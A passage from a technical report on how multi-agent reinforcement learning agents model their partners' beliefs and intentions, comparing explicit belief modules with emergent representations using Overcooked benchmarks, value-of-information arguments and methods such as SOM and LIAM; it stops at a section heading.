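# Explicit and emergent models of other agents' beliefs and intentions in multi-agent reinforcement learning

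## What it means for a learning agent to model others

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical score, called the reward, for the result. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase its reward over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share one environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. An agent can therefore often get more reward by anticipating where the others are heading, what they have seen, and what they falsely believe.

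Designers can give an agent the ability to model others by adding an explicit model, a separate part trained to represent something about another agent. Alternatively, they can train the whole network on task reward alone and hope that information about the others forms inside it. If it does, the result is an emergent model, which much of the literature calls "implicit". The choice affects how well the agent performs, whether people can interpret what it represents, and whether anyone can prove anything about it. In this report, the modelling agent is the one that someone is building or evaluating. Any agent it acts with or against is an "other agent", which is a partner if the two share a reward and an opponent if their interests conflict.

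In Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen that many researchers use, two cooks fetch onions, boil them into soup and serve it on plates, and both earn the same reward. Suppose that each cook sees only the part of the room around it. One cook, the modelling agent, has just put the last onion into the pot while its partner stood in the far corner. The partner now sets off for either the onions or the plates. If the modelling agent reasons only from the full pot, it will expect its partner to fetch a plate and will start on onions for the next soup. But the partner last saw the pot empty, so it fetches an onion too, and nobody brings a plate. A modelling agent that allowed for the partner's false belief would have fetched the plate itself.

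### The formal setting

The usual mathematical description of such a situation is the partially observable stochastic game. The textbook chapter *State Uncertainty* traces it to Kuhn's work of 1953 on games and information, which Hansen and colleagues later brought into artificial intelligence. Recent work such as *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) still starts from it. As Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, defines it, the game has these parts:

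- a set of agents, numbered 1 to n;
- a set of states and a probability distribution over the starting state (in the kitchen, a state records where both cooks stand, what they carry and what the pot contains);
- for each agent i, a set of actions and a set of observations;
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a), the probability that the agents' joint action a turns state s into state s′;
- an observation rule Z(o | s′, a), the probability that the agents jointly receive the observations o = (o₁, …, oₙ);
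- for each agent a reward function Rᵢ(s, a), and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

At every step, all agents act at once, the state changes, and each agent receives its own observation and reward. Agent i tries to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t weighted by γᵗ. If all the reward functions are identical, as in the kitchen, the game is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. If there is only one agent, the game is an ordinary partially observable Markov decision process.

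No agent sees the state, so each agent's policy uses its history hᵢ, which is everything it has observed and done so far, to give a probability πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) for each action. Because histories keep growing, engineers commonly use a recurrent neural network, which keeps a fixed-size vector called the hidden state and updates it from the previous vector and the newest observation as mₜ = f(mₜ₋₁, oₜ). The hidden state is the agent's memory, so if the partner walked towards the onions three steps ago and has since left the field of view, any trace of that must be in mₜ.

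A single agent can act optimally by keeping a probability distribution over the possible states instead of remembering its whole history, because that history contains all the information in the system about the hidden state. As Garrido-Merchán explains, this argument fails when there is a second agent. The partner's next move depends on the partner's history, which the modelling agent has never seen, so the modelling agent needs a joint probability distribution over the state and that history. It may know that the pot is full, for example, and still be unable to predict which way the partner will turn. The partner has the same problem, so its beliefs about the modelling agent also matter. One agent's belief about what another agent believes is a second-order belief, and higher orders follow in the same way. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi formalised this hierarchy in 2005. In general, no finite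 summary of the history is sufficient for optimal action in the way that the distribution over states is for a single agent.

The formalism requires only a function from histories to actions, with no condition on what happens inside that function. It therefore does not imply that a good agent must contain a model of its partner's mind, which is why the question is open to dispute.

### How several agents train

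When several agents learn at once, their policies keep changing, so each agent optimises against what lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh (2025) describe as a moving target. Experimenters sometimes avoid this by fixing the partners' policies. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) trains one learning cook alongside such partners and draws a new one for every episode, with hidden traits such as its speed at each task.

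A common alternative is self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself or with others that learn beside it. Self-play produces skilled teams whose conventions outsiders don't share. Garrido-Merchán gives a minimal example in which two agents each send one of two symbols and score 1 if the symbols match. One training run may settle on "always send 0" and another on "always send 1". Each run's agents score perfectly together, but a pair with one agent from each run scores 0. Working with a partner never met in training, without further learning, is called zero-shot coordination, and this example shows why a high score in self-play is poor evidence for it.

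Methods also differ in what the agents may know while they learn. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) distinguishes methods that centralise both training and execution, neither, or only training. The last of these, centralised training with decentralised execution, is the most common, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its usual form. During training, a critic, which is a network that estimates future reward, may take the full state and every agent's actions as input. At execution, the critic is removed and each agent acts on its own observations. Training may draw on almost anything, including the other agents' policies and network parameters, according to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024). This matters a great deal for explicit models, because a simulator holds the contents of the pot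 and the record of what the partner has seen, so during training it can provide the correct values of what the deployed agent will have to infer.

### Theory of mind, and beliefs, desires and intentions

The kitchen requires what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict behaviour. Premack and Woodruff coined the term in a 1978 paper on chimpanzees (Leslie, 1994).

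The standard test of it in children is the false-belief test. *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) adapted it from a puppet play by Wimmer and Perner, and The Transmitter's *Theory of mind in autism* describes the familiar version. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where she will look. By about age four, most children say she will look in the basket. Sally's belief has to be false for the test to work. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child could answer correctly just by knowing where it was, without thinking about Sally. The kitchen example has the same structure, with the pot in place of the basket.

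Failure on the test is harder to interpret than success, because the story might be difficult to follow. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Sally takes a Polaroid of the ball before Anne moves it, and the child has to predict where the ball will be in the picture. This task is about as hard as the original but doesn't require reasoning about anyone's mind. Tests of artificial agents need similar controls.

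*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) explains what a three-year-old lacks using a programming language, memo, whose basic statements include "knows", "wants" and "thinks". A "thinks" statement creates a separate small model of the world from the other person's point of view, and its contents may differ from the facts. A "knows" statement only gives the other person access to the observer's own variable. The paper applies both to a task in which a child learns that a candy box holds a pencil and must predict what a friend outside the room will expect to find. With "thinks" available, the program predicts that the friend will guess candy. In a reduced language that has "knows" but lacks "thinks", the closest program that runs predicts a pencil, which is also the typical answer at age three. An artificial cook that models its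 partner by copying its own picture of the kitchen has the same limitation, and training situations in which both cooks see the pot would not expose it.

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) scheme is an older vocabulary for describing minds in artificial intelligence. A belief is what an agent takes to be true of the world, a desire is a state of affairs it would like to bring about, and an intention is a goal it has committed to pursuing. The partner in the kitchen desires a finished soup, believes that the pot is empty, and therefore intends to fetch an onion. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI Architecture*, formalised the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of intention and gave intentions equal status with beliefs and desires. Rao and Georgeff (1995) later argued that systems in a class of practical applications need all three, and described one such system,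 an air-traffic management program under test at Sydney airport. Programmers wrote these attitudes into their agents by hand. A trained network is not guaranteed to have them, so an agent whose partner is also a trained network may be modelling something that contains nothing corresponding neatly to an intention.

### Attempts at a definition

Researchers still disagree about what would count as theory of mind in a machine. In *ToM4AI 2026*, the proceedings of a workshop on the subject, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) describe a "ravine" between the scientific and engineering understandings of the term. Some formal definitions follow the scientific understanding and others the engineering one.

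Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, defines the problem as learning a mapping from agents to models. The mapping f takes a particular agent or class of agents and returns a model m, which takes a scene and returns a set of "insights" about that agent, such as its intention, its likely next decision or its emotional state. In the kitchen, f would return a model of this particular partner, and that model would take the current scene and return "heading for the onions; believes the pot is empty". Cuzzolin leaves the form of the insights open, so the definition alone excludes very little, and even a program that only predicts the partner's next step would satisfy it. Most of the restrictions come from eight accompanying principles, under which the mapping should, among other things, keep updating with experience, handle beliefs about beliefs,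 and represent its own uncertainty.

A definition by behaviour comes from Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, who separate two quantities. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict, and its measure is the distance between the other agent's actual actions and the predicted ones. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt. Its measure is regret, the reward that the best response to the other agent would have earned minus the reward the modelling agent did earn, summed over the interaction. (A best response is the policy that earns most against given policies of the others.)

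An agent can predict another agent's behavior accurately and still fail to act on the prediction. Riemer and colleagues had language models play a hundred rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that repeated one move throughout. LLaMA-2 70B, an open model from 2023, predicted 96.8% of the opponent's moves. If it had acted on its predictions, it would have lost only 0.048 points per round compared with perfect play. It actually lost 0.971, about as much as random play would lose. Much newer models show a similar gap on harder problems. On the hard tasks of *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation under restricted information, seven frontier models averaged 45.0% on questions about beliefs and 0.0% on completing the tasks reliably.

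*A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) tries to build that connection into the theory. Its agents maximise reward by best responding to the others at successive levels of reasoning. The paper leaves experiments to future work.

### From emergent to explicit

Actual designs vary in how much of the model their designers deliberately built in. The table orders them by that amount and applies each to the kitchen example.

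| Design | Training signal | What the cook holds about its partner |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Reward | Only what is in view at this moment |
| Memory alone | Reward | Whatever helped to earn reward, somewhere in the hidden state |
| Unlabelled embedding | Reward and an auxiliary loss | A vector that helps to predict the partner; no entry has a name |
| Labelled variables beside the policy | Reward and labels | "Heading for onions: 0.8", which the policy is free to ignore |
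| Labelled variables the policy must act through | Reward and labels | The same number, now on the path to every action |

Mon-Williams and colleagues trained two kinds of agent on reward alone: a feedforward network without memory, which served as a baseline, and recurrent agents, in whose hidden states they later found information about the partner. Agents can also be trained with an auxiliary loss, an extra objective such as predicting the other agent's next action. LIAM, which Papoudakis and colleagues published in 2021, uses an auxiliary loss to form an embedding, a vector of learned numbers. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) describes LIAM as learning the embedding by reconstructing the other agents' local information, then giving the embedding to the policy as an additional input.

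Some methods use labels to train a model of another agent. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a network on true labels from the Overcooked environment to output a probability for each intention on a fixed list, such as picking up an onion from the pile. Such a network's predictions can be displayed alongside a policy without affecting its actions. The labelled variables form a bottleneck if all information has to pass through them before it reaches the action. *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) puts a layer of labelled beliefs inside the policy and adds a residual, an unlabelled channel for information the labels don't capture.

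Some designs do not fit neatly into one row. *SkyNet* (2026) treats the recurrent hidden state of a planning agent as an implicit belief and adds auxiliary heads that predict outcomes. The heads shape the hidden state, but the system maintains no separate distribution over what the agent cannot observe.

The table also separates two properties that are easily confused, explicitness and semantic grounding. A model is explicit if it is a separate part of the agent, trained to represent something about another agent. A variable is semantically grounded if training ties it to a stated fact or mental state, so that people can read its value and check it. A model can be explicit without being grounded. For example, an engineer can locate LIAM's embedding vector, log it and remove it, but can't tell from reading one of its entries whether the partner wants onions or plates.

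### The dispute

Oguntola and colleagues argue for starting with beliefs. "Rather than solving a task and hoping it induces a theory of mind", they learn grounded beliefs first and use them as a signal for solving the task. Like Aru and colleagues, they worry that a network may take shortcuts, using a simpler rule or an accidental regularity to solve a social task that a person may solve by thinking about minds. It is difficult to tell from the score alone which happened. For example, a cooking agent that has learned "when the partner turns left, fetch a plate" may seem to understand its partner until the kitchen layout changes.

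Mon-Williams and colleagues asked whether flexible cooperation requires dedicated machinery. They trained ordinary recurrent agents with many different partners on reward alone, then looked for a model of the partner in the trained agents. They found one, most clearly where the agent could influence which task its partner worked on. With this approach, the designer does not have to decide in advance what is worth knowing about a partner. However, the model they found was a record of how fast the partner was at each task. Speed is useful to know, but it is neither a belief nor an intention, and an agent could track it perfectly and still fail the false-belief test in the kitchen.

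Riemer and colleagues give a more general argument against insisting on an explicit model. In reinforcement learning, methods with and without a model can express the same behaviours, so no behaviour requires an explicit model. That seems right, but it concerns only which policies exist, not which ones training will find from limited experience with a limited set of partners. The latter is an empirical question, and an auxiliary loss or a set of labels could help or hinder training.

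The weak point of explicit models is their labels for other agents' mental states. Cuzzolin doubts that true information about mental states is available in any realistic scenario, and suspects that it may not even exist. The problem is smaller in simulation. Oguntola and colleagues take their labels from the environment, and during training they can read the other agents' beliefs directly because every agent, unlike a human, has the same kind of belief layer.

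### What reading and proving would require

Interpretability here means that a person can inspect the agent in the middle of a task and find out what it represents about the other agent. This requires some quantity inside the agent that has a stated meaning and usually has the right value. The agent's actions must also depend on that quantity, because otherwise it can't explain them, even if it is accurate. In an explicit model, labels supply the meaning from the start. In an emergent model, researchers have to recover it, usually by training a probe, a small classifier that reads a stated quantity from the network's internal activity. With either design, researchers can test directly whether the actions depend on the quantity by changing it from "onions" to "plates" and seeing whether the cook does something else.

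Verifiability requires a proof that covers every situation in a stated range, whereas a test covers only the situations somebody thought to try. To get a proof, an engineer needs a precise property, a mathematical description of the environment and of how the other agents may behave, and a policy simple enough for a checking program to handle. Some properties, such as "the two cooks never collide", concern only behaviour and make sense even for a network with no labels. A property like "if the partner believes the pot is empty, the modelling agent fetches the plate" mentions a belief, so a proof needs a variable to represent it. Even then, the proof would cover only the step from the variable to the action. It could establish that the cook fetches the plate whenever its estimate exceeds 0.9, but the estimate of the partner's belief could still be wrong.

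Labeling an agent's attitudes also doesn't make proofs about them easy to compute. Rao (1996) reported that programmers of belief-desire-intention agents wrote out all of the agents' attitudes by hand, but tended to store them as plain data structures instead of operators in a logic, mainly because theorem-proving and model-checking in the full logics were too complex.

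## Deciding whether a task needs a model of the other agent

A model of the other agent takes effort to train and adds a possible source of error. It is worth adding only if knowing the other agent's beliefs or intentions would sometimes change the modelling agent's best action, and an engineer can often check this before building anything.

### What knowing the partner is worth

In a version of the kitchen task with only one decision, the partner is one of two types, each with probability 0.5. One type always fetches onions next and the other always fetches plates, and the agent must choose its own job before seeing what the partner does. The team earns 10 if the two jobs complement each other and 4 if both cooks fetch the same thing. An agent that ignores the type earns 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 on average, whichever job it picks. An agent that knew the type would earn 10, so a model of the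 partner can add at most 3. An agent whose model predicts the type with 80% accuracy earns 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 on average.

If a finished soup is now on the counter and delivering it earns 9 with either type of partner, an agent with no model delivers it and earns 9. An agent that keeps acting on its guess, which is right 80% of the time, still earns 8.8, less than it would earn with no model. The guess would have to be right more than five times in six for acting on it to earn more than delivering the soup.

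| What the modelling agent does | Average reward without the safe action | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the partner's type | 7 | 9 |
| Always acts on an 80% guess | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Acts on the guess only if that pays | 8.8 | 9 |
| Knows the type | 10 | 10 |

The loss comes from treating a guess as a fact. Write θ for whatever the agent doesn't know about its partner, y for the model's output, a for the action and u for the reward. The value of the model is then

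V = E_y[ maxₐ E[u(a, θ) | y] ] − maxₐ E[u(a, θ)],

the best average reward with the output minus the best without it. This cannot be negative, because an agent can always ignore y. The guarantee assumes that the agent's probabilities are correct and that the partner's behaviour doesn't depend on whether anyone is modelling it.

A model's value depends on its confidence in each episode as well as its overall accuracy. Suppose that a model assigns probability 1 to the correct option in 60% of episodes and equal probability to both options in the other 40%. Its best guess is still right 80% of the time. But the agent can now take the complementary job when the model's prediction is certain and deliver the soup when it isn't, which earns an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6. The agent loses that gain if it receives only the model's top label.

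Decision theorists call V the value of information, a concept that dates to Howard (1966). *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) builds on a test by Nilsson and Lauritzen that needs no numbers. The test starts from a graph of which facts affect which decisions and rewards, and repeatedly deletes links that cannot bring useful information to a decision. For example, if the reward depends on the partner only through the plate it is visibly holding, knowing the partner's belief about the pot has no value to the agent.

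The same reasoning limits how many kinds of partner an agent should tell apart. In *Minimal Mental Models*, Pynadath and Marsella (2007) merged candidate models of another agent by three criteria: the models led to the same behaviour, their outcomes were equally good for the modelling agent, or the loss from merging them was below a set amount. With the soup on the counter, telling the two types apart is worth at most 1, so a designer who can accept that loss can drop the distinction.

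Judging a model of the other agent by a single decision can understate its value, because what an agent learns about a partner now may help it later. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) describes methods that count what an action may reveal about the other agent as part of that action's value.

Nobody can write out the payoffs of a realistic task, but in simulation an engineer can train one policy that receives the partner's true type or belief as an extra input and one that doesn't. The difference in their scores estimates the most that a model of the partner could add. The estimate may be too low, because the first policy may not learn to use the extra input.

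### What common benchmarks require

An easier check is to remove the agent's memory. In the kitchen, the modelling agent can work out its partner's false belief only by remembering where the partner stood when the last onion went in. If a policy without memory scores just as well, the score did not depend on tracking that kind of belief.

In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026), Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues ran this check on 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks. The benchmarks were MPE, in which simple particles move to landmarks; SMAX, a simplified StarCraft battle, with maps in an older and a newer style; MaBrax, in which different agents control the joints of one robot; the card game Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards but their own; and both versions of Overcooked. They trained recurrent and memoryless policies with two standard algorithms: IPPO, which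 gives each agent its own critic, and MAPPO, which uses a centralised critic. They tuned the hyperparameters for each scenario and ran each setting with ten random seeds. They counted memory as useful if recurrent policies scored significantly higher than memoryless ones in matched runs and chose actions that depended on their history.

To describe how the trained agents behaved, the researchers estimated several kinds of mutual information, written I(X; Y | Z): how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y when Z is already known. For an agent i and a teammate j, with O for the current observation, A for the action and H for the history, they measured:

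- **observation–action relevance**, I(Oᵢ; Aᵢ), which is high when an agent mostly reacts to what it sees now;
- **history–action relevance**, I(Hᵢ; Aᵢ | Oᵢ), what the agent's past adds to that;
- **private information flow**, I(Hᵢ, Oᵢ; Aⱼ | Hⱼ, Oⱼ), what agent i's information adds to a prediction of j's action from j's own information;
- **action–action coupling**, I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ | Oᵢ, Oⱼ), how far the two act in step at the same moment;
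- **directed action information**, the average over time of what i's past adds to a prediction of j's next action from j's past.

They then shuffled each agent's actions within every episode and repeated the estimates. They counted a property as present only if the original estimate exceeded the average estimate from the shuffled data. The table gives the number of scenarios in which each property was present.

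| Benchmark | Memory raises the score | Private information flow | Action–action coupling | Directed action information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, older maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, newer maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi, two players | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
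| Overcooked | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| OvercookedV2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| All | 16 of 37 | 26 of 37 | 24 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

Memory gave a reliable advantage in 16 of the 37 scenarios (43%). In the other 21, policies that used only the current observation did about as well or better. History–action relevance still exceeded its shuffled baseline in all 37, so agents often carried information about the past that did not improve their performance. Finding information about the partner's past in an agent's memory is therefore not evidence that the task requires it.

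In MPE, the benefit of memory depends heavily on what the agents can see. In the Speaker-Listener task, one agent knows the goal and can guide the other only through a narrow message channel, and memory raised the score by 14.8 points. In Simple Reference, each agent sees the other's goal and has a much wider channel. Memory raised the score by 6.5 points there, and history influenced actions less than in the other MPE tasks.

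The memory comparison is the most useful of these results for deciding whether to build a model. The other columns are lenient, because Tessera and colleagues took the highest value over all agents and training methods. Private information flow has the more serious problem that its true value is zero for decentralised agents. Such an agent chooses its action from its own history and observation, so once those are fully known, nothing its teammate knows can improve a prediction of that action. A positive estimate means the estimation did not fully account for the agent's own information.

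The memory comparison is also limited because it measures what these algorithms learned, which may be less than the task allows. On one layout of the original Overcooked, where both agents see everything, recurrent policies scored 220 points lower than memoryless ones. They could have matched the memoryless policies by ignoring their memory, so the deficit must come from training. The paper likewise attributes the null result in Hanabi to a failure to exploit recurrence. An agent may also use memory only to keep track of the room, so a benefit from memory doesn't show that a task needs a model of the other agent.

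### Agents that train together can avoid the problem

Rewarding agents for predicting one another does not guarantee that they learn to do so from what they observe. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) put four agents in a game where each one acts, predicts the others' actions, and shares a reward for accurate predictions. Agents with normal observations scored 9.97 with memory and 9.59 without. Blind agents, which observed nothing, scored 8.94 with memory and 9.23 without. The blind agents had settled on fixed patterns of action during training, which made them easy to predict.

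When the researchers replaced two of the four agents with ones that followed fixed rules, every variant fell to between 4.0 and 4.8. They then trained new agents alongside two partners that cycled through their actions from a random starting point, so agreeing on actions in advance could not help. Recurrent agents learned to predict the cycles, memoryless ones did worse, and blind ones failed. The architecture could already model other agents, but the first version of the game did not require it.

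### What Overcooked tests, and what its successor changed

Overcooked has been a popular test of zero-shot coordination, and agents trained in self-play often fail it. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) found that they fail because a new partner leads them into situations they never met in training, rather than because they lack a model of the partner.

The paper illustrates this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, each of which lights a numbered bulb. The bulb's number is always odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob can identify the animal without any prior agreement with Alice. Pairs trained together still fail with new partners, because each Bob has learned only the few bulbs that his own Alice uses. A Bob trained with an Alice who presses buttons at random succeeds with every partner.

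In Overcooked itself, Gessler and colleagues collected situations that arose when independently trained agents played together, known as cross-play, and used them as starting points for training episodes. Each agent still trained only with itself, so no two agents could develop a shared convention. The table shows average cross-play scores.

| Original layout | Ordinary self-play | With the added starting situations |
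|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 59 | 140 |

Two layouts had almost no problem initially, and the others improved greatly with no change to how the agents represent partners. The explanation is incomplete, since agents on Coordination Ring still scored 71 points less with strangers than with themselves. But the original game is also fully observable. Both cooks always see the pot, so the false belief in this report's kitchen example can't arise.

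OvercookedV2 limits each agent's view to a set distance and can randomise starting positions. It also adds several ingredients and a recipe that changes, shown on a display that only one cook may be able to see. The new layouts pose different problems for the cook who can't see it:

- In **Grounded Coordination**, the informed cook can pay a small cost to press a button that reveals the recipe.
- In **Test-Time Protocol Formation**, there is no such button. The cooks have to work out a code during play, from feedback on whether each delivery was correct.
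- In **Demo Cook**, the informed cook can show the recipe by putting the first ingredient in the pot.

Training from more starting situations was no longer enough. On the simple Test-Time layout, self-play agents averaged 145 when paired with themselves and −81 with unfamiliar partners. Scores can be negative because wrong deliveries lose points. Adding starting situations raised the score with unfamiliar partners only to −55. On the simple Demo Cook layout, it raised that score from 36 to 112, so part of the difficulty there still comes from unfamiliar situations.

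This seems to conflict with the memory comparison, in which memory helped in none of the 11 OvercookedV2 scenarios, probably because those agents trained together. Gessler and colleagues saw self-play agents signal the recipe by placing an ingredient on the middle counter, and a cook that has learned this signal can read it from its current view. With a stranger, the cook has to remember which signal was showing when it served each dish and whether the dish was right. Whether a kitchen requires a model of the partner can therefore depend on who the partner is.

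Gessler and colleagues expected further progress to need new learning algorithms. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026), Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues instead had language models write policies as ordinary programs and refine them by testing in self-play. These programs achieved the best cross-play scores on all six new layouts. On the simple Test-Time layout, programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 172 in cross-play, while no earlier method exceeded 7.

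Some of the programs contain explicit, readable models of the partner. One assigns probabilities to 17 explanations of what its partner's position and direction mean, including that they mean nothing, and updates them after deliveries. Another signals the recipe with markers and keeps probabilities for how its partner reads them. But a third just switches to a different signal if the pot stays empty for 20 steps. Chirra and colleagues did not test versions with the beliefs removed, so we don't know how much the beliefs contribute.

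### What this means for both routes

If a task can be solved without a model of the partner, a high score on it is not evidence that an agent uses an explicit model or has learned an emergent one. An agent with a labelled belief module may succeed on Cramped Room without using the module, and a network trained on reward alone may succeed there without representing its partner. Negative results on such a task are equally uninformative. If adding a belief module doesn't raise the score, a model of the partner may not have been useful there, and if researchers find no emergent model, training on the task may not have rewarded learning one.

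A task designed for this purpose would make the best action depend on the partner's belief. In the kitchen, a designer could pair episodes that look identical at the moment of choice but differ in whether the partner saw the last onion go in. With the rewards from the start of this section and no safe action, a policy that uses only the current observation could average at most 7, while one that also used what the partner had seen could average 10. Even a score of 10 could come from a shortcut, such as reacting to whether the partner had been nearby.

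## Choosing what to predict about the other agent

If knowing about the other agent helps with a task, an engineer still has to choose what the model should predict. Intentions aren't recorded in any log, so most methods train the model to predict something that is, as a proxy for those intentions. Researchers have mainly used five prediction targets.

| What the model predicts | In the kitchen | What the choice assumes |
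|---|---|---|
| The next action | "Steps left" | Looking one step ahead is enough |
| The current observation | "Sees the counter; the pot is out of view" | What the partner sees and does affects what the modelling agent sees |
| A goal from a fixed list | "Fetching an onion" | The designer can list the goals, and the partner is pursuing one of them |
| A future state | "Beside the onions in four steps" | Where the partner ends up reveals what it was after |
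| The modelling agent's own future reward | "The next 20 steps will earn little" | The partner matters only through its effect on that reward |

Of the five targets, only the goal is strictly an intention, and none is a belief. The partner's observation comes closest to a belief, but the partner's false belief about the pot comes from something it failed to see several steps ago. Training a model only to reconstruct the partner's current view does little to encourage it to retain that information. Training it to predict the partner's next step does encourage this, because the partner's direction depends on what it believes.

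### A goal from a fixed list

An early method, Self Other-Modeling (SOM), has the modelling agent work out which goal would have made it act as the other agent just did. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave the agent a single policy network f, with weights θ, and used it in two ways:

π_self = f(s_self, z_self, ẑ_other; θ)

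π_other = f(s_other, ẑ_other, z_self; θ)

Here s is the state from one agent's point of view, z_self is the modelling agent's goal, and ẑ_other is its estimate of the other agent's goal. The first line chooses the modelling agent's action. The second swaps the roles and predicts what the other agent would do if ẑ_other were its goal. When the other agent acts, the program computes the loss −log π_other(a) for the observed action a and adjusts ẑ_other by gradient descent without changing θ. It usually makes ten of these adjustments per step. After each episode, the program uses the reward to train θ.

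The estimate has one entry for each goal on the list, so people can read it. But the policy receives only the top-scoring goal, without the information about confidence that accounted for the difference between 8.8 and 9.6 in the soup example.

In one test, two agents with a shared reward collected coins of three colours. Each agent had a colour that the other didn't know. Coins of either agent's colour raised the reward, and coins of the third colour lowered it. SOM agents, which infer their partner's goal, picked up significantly more coins of their partner's colour than of the harmful colour. Raileanu and colleagues also trained agents to predict their partner's next action instead of its goal. These agents predicted about half of the actions correctly but picked up as many harmful coins as coins of their partner's colour. In a competitive crafting game, SOM agents won about 75–80% of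 games against agents without a goal model. Their lead was smaller in a game where one agent had to hold a door open for the other, partly because they took longer to identify the goal. Across the three games, their estimates settled on the right goal in roughly 60–80% of episodes.

These games suited the method because both agents saw the whole grid and the other agent behaved much as the modelling agent would have in its place. In the kitchen, SOM would use the true state, in which the pot is full, to explain why the partner is walking towards the onions, because it cannot represent the partner's belief that the pot is empty. Later work kept the fixed list of goals but changed the inference. For example, *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024) keeps a probability for every goal and updates it by Bayes' rule as the other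 agent acts.

### What the other agent sees and does

LIAM needs no list of goals. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, feed the modelling agent's own observations and past actions into a recurrent encoder, which produces an embedding zₜ. From zₜ, a decoder tries to reconstruct what the other agent observes, oₜ′, and does, aₜ′, at the same moment. Over an episode of H steps, the loss is

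L = (1/H) Σₜ [ ‖ô(zₜ) − oₜ′‖² − log p(aₜ′ | zₜ) ],

where ô(zₜ) is the reconstructed observation and p(aₜ′ | zₜ) is the probability that the decoder gave to the actual action. The true values are necessary only in training. The policy takes zₜ as an input next to its own observation, but its gradients don't reach the encoder. The embedding therefore holds whatever helps to reconstruct the other agent, whether or not that earns reward.

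One baseline in the LIAM experiments was a recurrent policy trained on reward alone, which allows a direct comparison with the emergent approach. In all three test environments, LIAM's returns were closer to those of an agent that saw the other agent's observations and actions during play than to the recurrent baseline's. This is good evidence that the auxiliary loss helped, but LIAM learned from data that the baseline never received, and the other agents in the evaluation followed the same ten fixed policies as in training.

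In a communication game, removing either the other agent's actions or its observations from LIAM's prediction loss lowered returns significantly. An encoder that predicted only the modelling agent's own data did worst of all the variants, so an extra prediction task was not enough by itself. Papoudakis and colleagues also tried a classifier that identified which of the ten policies the other agent was using. It nearly matched LIAM in the communication game, where the policies used clearly different messages, but fell behind in the other two environments, where it could not tell the policies apart.

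LIAM's embedding falls between labelled variables and a purely emergent model, because its entries have no names but the decoder can translate parts of it. In the communication game, each agent has to reach the landmark that matches its own colour, but only its partner can see that colour. A reconstruction of the partner's observation therefore includes the modelling agent's colour, and after ten steps the reconstructed colour was right more than 90% of the time. In one episode the modelling agent was red. The decoded values for the three colours were nearly equal at first. By step 7 the value for blue was highest and the agent was heading for the blue landmark. After a few more exchanges of messages, the value for red was highest and the agent turned round.

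The decoded colour is useful to monitor, but the policy acts on zₜ. An engineer who sees "blue" and knows it is wrong can't fix the behaviour by overwriting the word. They would have to find a change to zₜ that makes the policy act as it would for "red".

*Integrating Agent Modelling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Santosh, 2024) extended this kind of encoder to settings where the other agents are still learning, and added their rewards as a possible target. Reconstructing rewards and action frequencies brought significant improvements. Santosh also points out that predicting the action taken requires only a recording, while matching the full distribution of possible actions requires access to the other agent's policy.

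### A future state

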